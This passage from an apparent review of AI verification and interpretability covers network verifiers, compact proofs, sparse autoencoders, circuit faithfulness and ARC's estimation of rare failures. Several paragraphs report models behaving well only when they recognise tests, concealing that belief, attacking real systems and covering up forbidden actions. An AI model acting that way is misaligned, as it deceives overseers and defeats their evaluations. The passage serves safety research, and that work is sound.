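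A verifier is a complicated program and may contain bugs. The organisers penalised 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The winner's penalised answer came from a benchmark that the winner's developers had proposed, in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks seldom find.

Rounding is another problem. Most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of every operation, and different machines may round differently. If an output is very close to the safety limit, a network may be safe in exact arithmetic but unsafe when it runs on a computer. The organisers fixed the software version and set a small tolerance so that everyone got the same verdict. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but not necessarily correct on every machine.

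Verifiers could instead write proofs that a small, trusted program checks, so that bugs in the verifier would no longer matter. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, a "yes" usually means a large program has finished its calculations and reported success.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

General-purpose verifiers use a network's weights but no explanation of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether using such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and none of the neurons that make up much of a normal transformer.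 On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all sequences, not just those near one example. Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any model with this design, never gives a figure above the model's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, run on a particular model to give a bound for that model. The theorem is short compared with the list of weights, so the proof's length is effectively the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

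Running the model on every sequence gives its exact accuracy but takes around 140 trillion operations. To find a shorter calculation, the researchers reverse-engineered one of the models. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, so the largest number in the sequence usually dominates, and the head then copies that number to the output. The other 150 models work the same way.

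The second strategy uses only part of this understanding. It separates the model into a path that decides where to attend, a path that copies what the head attends to, and a path that bypasses the head. For models of this design, Gross and colleagues proved that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough to show that the model is correct on many others. The calculation takes about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. They call it the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

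The advantage over brute force is greater with longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. The researchers also tested their strategies on 604 other models with various input lengths. Since the theorem holds for every model of the same design, a new model of that design requires only a new run of the calculation. This eases the worry that developers will replace a model before its proof is finished, although a new frontier model may differ from the last one by much more than its random starting point.

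The other 100 strategies are even shorter and rely on more of the explanation. Some replace the full table of attention scores with its main pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, and treat the rest as error. One of the better strategies takes about two million operations and guarantees 70% accuracy, though the models are actually right more than 99.9% of the time. Without a technique for separating the average size of a quantity from its variation, the same strategy guarantees only 35%. Several others guarantee around 30%, and the worst guarantee practically nothing.

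The tightness of a bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. In models where the main pattern accounted for more of the attention scores, proof strategies of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. Tightness is therefore a measure of the explanation's quality. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to assume the worst case for that part, which weakens the guarantee.

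### Why small errors accumulate

The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. In each table, one pattern dominates and the rest is small. Replacing the product of the tables with its main pattern causes little error. Simplifying each table before multiplying would take less computation, and the error in each would again be small. But the proof would then have to allow for these errors combining in the most damaging way. This makes the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

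Depth would make this worse. Suppose the best available bound allows an error to double at each layer. After 50 layers, the bound would allow an initial error of one millionth to grow to about one billion. In the real network, errors may mostly cancel out or shrink, but a proof cannot rely on this unless someone has shown why it happens.

For the small transformers, the only way Gross and colleagues found to show that small errors do not build up was to multiply the tables out in full, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. They suspect that for many networks no short, understandable explanation for this exists. If they are right, better interpretability would help less than one might hope, since researchers could understand everything that matters to a model's behaviour and still be unable to prove much about it. As a way around this, they suggest estimating the typical error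 instead of bounding the worst, though the result would no longer be a proof.

Gross and colleagues studied a one-layer model on a task with an obvious right answer, so their experiment cannot settle whether compact proofs are possible for frontier models. They leave that question open and think much depends on whether interpretability itself will scale. As a modest next step, they planned to study one-layer transformers with ordinary ReLU neurons, trained to do modular (clock-face) addition.

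Two of the 2026 papers do the reverse, using verification to check explanations. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to account for its behaviour. They run the circuit and the full network side by side on the same input and use a verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. (The two identical neurons in the earlier example are a small version of this.) On small image classifiers, they found circuits that provably match the network across whole regions of inputs, while circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching after a tiny change to the input.

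Zhang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in its first layer that detect a repeated name. The bounds at this layer do not need the sampled estimate. When the inputs may vary by 0.0005, the method can prove that one head keeps its main target in all 60 test sentences, but it can prove this for the other head in only one sentence. The two heads had been put in the same category based on individual sentences.

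### Whether AI can write the proofs

AI systems have become extremely good at formal mathematics, so they may soon be able to prove whatever anyone needs to know about a network. Suppose an AI could write proofs millions of lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Such a prover could find proofs that no person could write by hand. If researchers had only an impractically long proof about a network, they could also use the prover to look for a shorter one.

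But a shorter proof may not exist, and making proofs longer helps little. If each line of a proof settled one case, even 17 million lines would cover only about 24 undecided neurons, because each neuron doubles the number of cases. Even the aircraft networks have 300 neurons. Verifiers can handle those networks because good bounds settle huge numbers of cases together, and whether such bounds exist depends on the weights. A better prover will find such bounds more often, but only where they exist.

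Success with ordinary software is also a poor guide to success with networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates for AI-written proofs about program code, which he expected to improve quickly: 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. But a programmer normally has a reason to think a program works, such as that a counter can never exceed the length of a list, and the prover has to recover that reason and make it exact. Training a network keeps whatever weights produce good outputs, whether or not there is a compact reason why they do.

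The property may also be false, and an AI can then at best find a counterexample, as happened for most of the sentence classifiers' properties. In another part of the competition, on networks that recognise traffic signs, the winner found counterexamples for 36 of 45 properties and proved none.

AI can still make a large difference to the tools. A team at Stony Brook University used the coding tool Claude Code to produce a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the competition, settling only 56 fewer questions in the main track than the winner. AI might similarly take over devising strategies like those of Gross and colleagues, by repeatedly interpreting a model, proposing a theorem and testing how tight the resulting bound is. A calculation that read each of a trillion weights a few times would be feasible, but it is unclear whether any calculation of that size could keep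 the errors under control.

Developers could also change the weights to make the network easier to verify. The textbook cited above describes a theoretical result that, for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and that even simple interval bounds can verify. However, the known construction probably makes this second network exponentially large. In practice, researchers add a penalty for loose bounds during training.

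The competition included six image classifiers that researchers had trained in this way. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. When the permitted change was four times as large, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5% for a network of the same design. Even with this training, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts did not finish within 1,000 seconds. A developer might accept this loss of accuracy in a component that has to be safe, but probably not in a general-purpose model, whose value lies in its abilities. This kind of training also needs an exact definition of the target property, and nobody has one for "does not deceive".

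## Explaining a model through simpler replacement parts

Gross and colleagues could write short proofs because they knew what each part of their one-layer transformer did. Nobody knows this about a frontier model, and the first difficulty is finding parts whose function someone can describe. For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons, the obvious candidates, made little sense on their own, so they trained simpler networks to imitate parts of the model and studied those networks instead.

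### Why single neurons are hard to read

In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that in 2023 an automated project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

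The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. Suppose a model has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is about cats, cars or chess. It could use (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess, which are three directions spaced evenly around a circle. Neither number stands for a single topic, because the first is nonzero for all three topics and the second for two.

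The model can still recover the topic. To score a topic, it multiplies the two numbers by that topic's direction and adds the results. A text about cats scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros. The scheme fails when a text combines topics. A text about both cats and cars produces the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87), and those two topics score only 0.5 each. If most topics are absent from most texts, such overlaps are rare, and the model loses little by using the same two numbers for every topic. A model with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

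On this account, reading one neuron is like reading only the first of the two numbers, and researchers need to find the directions instead.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention adds something to the list, and then a block of neurons called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds something more. Let h be the list at some layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes h apart and puts it back together:

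SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The encoder, W_enc with its offsets b_enc, calculates a score for each feature. The function φ, often a ReLU, sets most scores to zero. The decoder, W_dec with its offsets b_dec, multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds up the results. There are many more features than numbers in h. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing h and penalises it for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any given input.

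In the example, an SAE would need only three features. Given the list for a text about cats, it activates one feature and rebuilds the list exactly. Given the list for a text about cats and cars, it activates the two correct features, but at half strength, so it rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the true list.

An SAE describes what the list contains at one point in the model but not how a layer changed it. A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It takes the MLP's input, h′, and tries to reproduce its output:

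TC(h′) = W_dec φ(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h′)

A transcoder can replace the MLP, which lets researchers follow a computation from feature to feature. Attention usually needs no replacement, because the attention weights directly show which tokens the model is using.

To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask another language model what those texts have in common. The label summarizes only those texts, so it may be wrong about others. It can also sound convincing when the feature reflects nothing the network has learned. Ladner and Althoff cite a finding that SAEs trained on networks with random weights get labels that score about as well as those for trained networks.

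To find the circuit behind a large model's behaviour, researchers typically replace the MLPs with transcoders, run a prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They then drop the weak contributions and test the remaining circuit by changing features in the original model. Anthropic found the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin with this kind of analysis. Because transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, researchers add a correction for each prompt. The corrected network gives the original model's output on that prompt, but part of the computation is in the unlabelled correction. Ladner and Althoff object that correcting each prompt separately partly defeats the purpose of finding the mechanism the model uses on all of them.

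### How closely the replacement matches the model

When someone reports that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, the feature usually belongs to the replacement network. The report describes the original model only as accurately as the replacement matches what that model computes, a property called faithfulness.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reports that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with reconstructions from the best SAEs of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires replacing activations at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse. Bushnaq also pointed out that an SAE could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, while raising the model's average prediction error only slightly. This is a problem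 for safety work because a feature involved in rare misconduct would hardly affect the average.

Average error on ordinary text also gives no information about error on unusual text. In September 2026 Ladner and Althoff tested replacement networks on sentences reworded to keep roughly the same meaning. They used published SAEs and transcoders for models from five open families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. For each sentence they took the 20 most active features before and after rewording, and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no features.

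The SAEs for GPT-2 did worst. In the layer with the least overlap, a slight rewording lowered the index from 1 to 0.27, or about eight or nine shared features out of 20, and a heavy rewording lowered it to 0.05, or about two. GPT-2's transcoders did best, at 0.70 and 0.38, and everything else fell in between. In one of the paper's examples, rewording a request changed its main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have blocked the original and approved the reworded version.

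These figures come from searching for bad cases, so worse ones may exist. The result may mean that the replacement misrepresented the model, or that the model itself processed the two sentences differently, in which case a faithful replacement should show different features. Stable features also don't guarantee a useful replacement, since a useless one that showed the same features for every input would have a perfect Jaccard index.

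Ladner and Althoff therefore measured faithfulness separately, with a verifier. Working one layer at a time, they defined a region around the activations produced by a sentence and its rewordings, then looked for a bound δ on the error in every entry of the SAE's reconstruction, anywhere in that region. For a transcoder, the error is measured against the MLP's output. The verifier proves that a particular δ holds, and a search of the region for large errors gives a lower limit on δ.

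The certified error was modest in GPT-2's first layers. In layer 1, the SAE was typically off by less than 1 in any entry, about as much as rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations. The errors grew in later layers, to a point where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still mean much. The errors found by searching grew too, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

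Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE for GPT-2's layer 6, penalising it for loose bounds, much as other researchers have trained image classifiers to be easier to verify. The certified error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used 81% fewer features, averaging about 14 at a time. Yet the verifier could guarantee that two or three of a sentence's top 20 features would stay in the top 20 under rewording, and no more than that, though more may stay in practice. They attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when the text was slightly reworded. That is plausible for a small model from 2019, and a more robust model might give steadier features, but nobody has certified one.

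Each certificate covers one layer, and the region for that layer comes from sampled activations. The certificates could cover the whole model only if each layer's region contained everything the previous layer could produce from its own region. At layer 6, the region was still about five times too small. Enlarging it makes the bounds looser, so Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining parts of the language model as well. That would reduce the model's ability somewhat, and only the developer could do it, not an outside auditor.

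Even a complete chain would show only that the replacement gives nearly the same numbers as the model. The replacement might still have no feature for what an auditor is looking for. A small numerical error can contain an important signal if later layers amplify it.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Researchers can also find circuits in the original network instead of a replacement. They usually switch off parts, keep those that seem necessary, and compare the resulting circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs. In the four small image networks that Hadad and colleagues studied, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found this way still matched the full network under every small change to the input. When the search removed only parts that passed a verifier's check, all the circuits matched, and they were only slightly larger. This search took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit,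 compared with less than a second for sampling.

"Switching off" a part needs a definition too. Researchers often set its activation to zero or to its average, but the network may never produce those values in normal use. When Hadad and colleagues let the removed parts take any values they could really have, circuits found with these two methods still matched the network in only 33% to 63% of cases. A search that accounted for all those values again reached 100%, but took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

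These guarantees show that a circuit can reproduce the output, but other circuits may do so too. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. One part computes x₂, two compute x₁, two compute whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, and one always outputs "false". The network outputs "true" when an odd number of the parts do. The two identical pairs cancel out, so the output always equals x₂.

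The first part alone is a perfect circuit, since it copies x₂. But the second and fourth parts together also give x₂ every time, by mixing in x₁ and then removing it. Someone who found that pair would have an exact explanation with no superfluous parts, and would wrongly conclude that the network needs x₁. SAEs have a similar problem. Two SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features, according to another result that Ladner and Althoff cite.

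This weakness is serious for a safety claim, because a model may still have a second circuit for sabotage after researchers disable the first.

The smallest circuit is not guaranteed to be the true one, and finding it can take enormous effort because a network with n parts has 2^n possible circuits. Trying to remove each part once takes about n checks, and repeating this on the remaining parts until no single part can be removed may take n². With a thousand parts and one second per check, that is 17 minutes or up to 12 days. The resulting circuit may still be larger than necessary, because two parts can cancel each other out and be removable only as a pair. In the toy network, removing any one of the first three parts breaks the circuit they form, but removing the second and third together does not.

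One shortcut, from Adolfi and colleagues, takes a number of checks that grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, or about ten for a thousand parts, but it guarantees only that at least one part of the circuit is essential. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest set that includes a part from every such group is the smallest circuit, provided that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Finding that set is itself an NP-complete problem, though modern solvers can often do it. This work all involved networks whose circuits contained a few dozen parts at most.

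### Reading the neurons after all

In 2026 several groups questioned whether replacement networks were necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to establish the idea of superposition, now thinks the field misread the main evidence for it. The late layers of InceptionV1 were unreadable largely because of flaws in the model's design. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did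 not combine unrelated ones.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Often, a neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of ideas started with one and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

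If this holds up, it removes much of the faithfulness problem, because a neuron is part of the model rather than an approximation of it. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count. In a reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the result applies to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

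Tests of usefulness have given mixed results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, seem to hide that knowledge instead of removing it.

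Labeling a neuron does not verify its behavior, because the label describes the inputs that activate it strongly and a proof must also cover weak activations. If 2% to 4% of the neurons in a million-neuron model were unexplained, that would leave 20,000 to 40,000 neurons. Even knowing what each neuron detects would not be enough to determine what millions of them do together.

### The dispute over full understanding

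How much of this matters depends on what interpretability is for. The ambitious aim is to take a network apart completely, so that researchers can say what it will do and why. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that working out what models are thinking is of "overriding importance". In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, and set 2027 as the company's target for detecting most model problems.

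Eight months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and using whatever method does best on that task. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. SAEs remained useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

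The team's favourite example, which Neel Nanda used to open the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test or have a circuit for its misbehaviour. This is an impressive way to improve a test, but it falls short of verification because the 8% still comes from sampled scenarios and the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests.

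Leo Gao of OpenAI has defended the ambitious aim and has worked on a different route to it. Gao and colleagues trained new language models instead of explaining ordinary ones afterwards. Most weights in these models are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. On simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, they could isolate small circuits that people can follow from start to finish. For a given size, a sparser model is easier to understand but performs worse, and the researchers had trouble keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Ladner and Althoff cite this work when they say that tracing circuits in the original model does not yet scale to frontier models.

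Others defend full understanding on principle. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to DeepMind by the blogger yogesh, argues that a tool meant to monitor a model's thoughts by putting them into words can report thoughts the model never had, and that researchers should either commit to understanding the model or admit that they are improving a metric. Some critics also doubt that anyone can choose important science by its expected benefits, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. Pragmatists answer that most progress comes from many modest improvements, and that a method that reduces risk now is worth having even if it never leads to a complete explanation.

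Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a society, and may have no short description in terms of their parts. Meteorologists, for example, do not forecast storms by following molecules. On this view, researchers should study large-scale patterns in a model's activations, and any summary brief enough for a person to grasp will leave out too much.

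The objection is strong against explanations meant for people but weaker against verification, which can use an explanation of any length if a computer can check it. But if a model's behaviour depends on millions of weak interactions, a proof still has to bound all of them together, and Gross and colleagues found that such bounds can become useless even in a one-layer model. Evidence that neurons are readable does not answer this, since each part of a complex system may be easy to describe even when the interactions between parts are not.

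Anthropic, which had pursued the ambitious aim longest, announced on December 3, 2026 that it was also changing course. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but the stated reasons for the change mostly concern the need for more immediate help with safety. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less by reading what it writes. Claude and other AIs have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time.

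Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, have become more important. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The design resembles an SAE with a paragraph in the middle instead of a list of features. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. But the training directly rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description could let the second copy rebuild the activation and still mislead a human reader. Faithfulness therefore remains in question, and it is harder to express as a bound here. Lindsey's team does not yet consider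 its tools for translating activations into text reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, which was still years from its deadline and was about diagnosing problems, many of which can be diagnosed without a complete account of the model. But verification by this route is less likely in the near future, because two of the laboratories best placed to attempt a complete account of a frontier model have put most of their effort elsewhere. AI agents may change that. Cammarata proposes using them to study neurons and test explanations on a scale that human researchers could never manage, which would remove the hours of human work that tracing a single prompt used to take. The agents would still need a way to show that their explanations had left out nothing important.

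## Estimating rare failures from a model's weights

If an explanation of a model left out nothing important, someone could use it to calculate how often the model fails without running the model and counting failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges explanations by this standard. It wants to derive numbers such as a model's rate of catastrophic failure from the weights, which are called mechanistic estimates. A mechanistic estimate is weaker than a proof because it may be wrong. But someone making one can assume that small errors mostly cancel out unless there is a reason they wouldn't, whereas Gross and colleagues had to allow for the worst case in their proofs.

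ARC is most interested in failures too rare for testing to find. Eric Neyman gives an example in *ARC progress update* (2025). Suppose a second program checks a model's outputs and flags the catastrophic ones. Researchers study its internals and find that it flags an output only when three conditions all hold. The conditions are independent, and each holds for one input in a million. The rate of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the conditions separately takes only about a million.

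The answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. A good method therefore needs a way to determine how the parts of a network depend on one another.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", only the rule that one may not assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It illustrates the rule by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors.

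A person using sampling might check 1,000 random numbers, find that 600 have an even number of prime factors, and estimate that 60% of all the numbers do. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that even and odd are equally common and that the result for one number gives no information about the result for another. It therefore uses the exact results for the 1,000 checked numbers and keeps 50% for the rest, so its estimate is only about one part in ten million above 50%.

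This may look perverse, since 600 out of 1,000 would be an extraordinary fluke if the true share were 50%. ARC's response is that if the assumptions fail, they fail for a reason, and someone can give that reason to the estimator as advice. (Here the assumptions work well. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers, implies that even and odd balance about as closely as coin flips would.)

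The rule is strict because a model, or a component inside it, might behave well only during tests.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC began to measure its methods against sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

The estimator takes a network's weights θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε. For every θ, there should be some π, roughly no longer than θ, that lets the estimator match or beat running about 1/ε² random inputs through the network, in both time and average squared error. For an ε of 0.01, that means about 10,000 runs.

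As stated, this has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, since no short explanation could list all the answers. On average, the estimator must perform as well as sampling does.

Neyman argues for the principle with a circuit of logic gates that has 100 true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE 49% of the time, while a simple analysis predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Across 2¹⁰⁰ input combinations, a gap that large can't be an accident, so something in the wiring must cause it. Perhaps several gates share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and about 502 of their 1,024 combinations give TRUE. In that case the explanation only has to identify which inputs matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024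 combinations, with about a tenth as many runs as sampling needed.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which one program trains the network while another builds the explanation under similar limits on computation. If building the explanation took as much computation as training, the total computation would double. Neyman considers that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, but a developer in close competition with others might disagree.

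### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main algorithm pushes a whole distribution of inputs through the network, layer by layer. It resembles the interval and zonotope methods, except that it tracks how likely values are rather than which values are possible.

It describes the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations. The second-order cumulants are their variances, which measure how much each activation varies, and their covariances, which measure how much two activations vary together. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how the distribution departs from one.

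Suppose a tiny network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. **Apply the weights.** One neuron receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another receives 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.
2. **Apply ReLU.** Turning the negative half of this bell curve into zeros gives a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.
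3. **Apply the next weights.** A neuron in the second layer receives the first neuron's output minus the second's. The mean is 0 and the variance is 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68.
4. **Apply ReLU again.** The algorithm treats the difference as a bell curve and estimates a mean output of 0.40 × √0.68, or about 0.33.

The true mean is about 0.28. Only the last step was inexact, because the difference between the two outputs does not follow a bell curve. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both neurons are off.

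In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, and such sums are usually much closer to a bell curve. The algorithm can reduce the remaining error by also tracking third- or fourth-order cumulants. To calculate how a ReLU changes these cumulants, it approximates the ReLU with polynomials suited to the bell curve, which turns the calculation into sums and products of cumulants.

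Higher-order cumulants take more computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, counting each ordered pair, and nearly 17 million third-order ones. Storing them more compactly reduces the computation by a factor of roughly the network's width.

Accuracy also depends on calculating each neuron's variance more exactly than the covariances between neurons, because the covariances usually shrink as the network gets wider and the variances do not. When ARC's researchers removed this refinement and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error, and the method did worse than sampling.

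### Beating sampling on untrained networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm on multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers with no attention. They drew the weights at random, as developers do before training. They then estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve and compared the result with an estimate from ordinary sampling.

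They proved that for networks of a fixed depth and large enough width n, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling. To bring the average squared error down to ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, and applies only when the required error is small enough. They expect they can extend it to other activation functions.

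The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. Wu and colleagues used about 17 billion samples to find the true averages, far more than the compute budget of any tested method allowed. At width 256, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling.

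Each layer adds to the error, which seems to grow roughly as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest cumulant order tracked. With third-order cumulants, doubling the depth makes the error about eight times larger. Sampling doesn't accumulate this error because each run goes through the real network.

The result on rare events is the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how often a value near the end of a four-layer network exceeds 3, giving it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error was under 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than that many samples could be expected to catch. It beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare for sampling. At such rates, sampling does worse than always answering "zero", because it usually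 finds nothing and occasionally finds one case, which makes its estimate far too high.

These comparisons use the number of arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it.

The estimates can also guide training. A rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, so the model may never be corrected for it. Training on an estimate could make such a disaster less likely even if it has never occurred. Wu and colleagues first tested this by training a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random network sixteen neurons wide. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

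Reading the weights can therefore work better than running the network. But these networks were untrained, and exceeding 3 is a much simpler event than sabotage.

### Why training makes estimation harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the important departures from a bell curve are of low order. Training can create high-order ones.

Suppose 20 neurons each output +1 or −1. The first 19 are independent coin flips, and the last is always the product of the others. Any 19 of the neurons are independent, but the product of all 20 is always +1. Only a cumulant of order 20 would reveal this. A layer of 256 neurons contains more than 10²⁹ groups of 20, so no algorithm could check them all. If the model did something dangerous whenever the product was −1, an estimator that tracked only low-order cumulants would put the chance of danger at one half, when it is zero. If the model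 instead did something dangerous whenever the product was +1, the estimator could miss that the behaviour always occurs.

ARC hopes to solve this with advice that specifies which high-order cumulants the estimator should track. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would update the advice after each training step so that the estimate stays accurate as the network learns. Another idea is to base the estimate on a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights.

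In 2025, Neyman reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second set of weights. ARC has also matched sampling on several problems outside neural networks. According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, these include estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But random formulas have no learned structure to find.

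ARC's researchers once studied rare outputs in real language models. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, methods using the models' internals beat naive sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks to look for a better theory.

### AlgZoo

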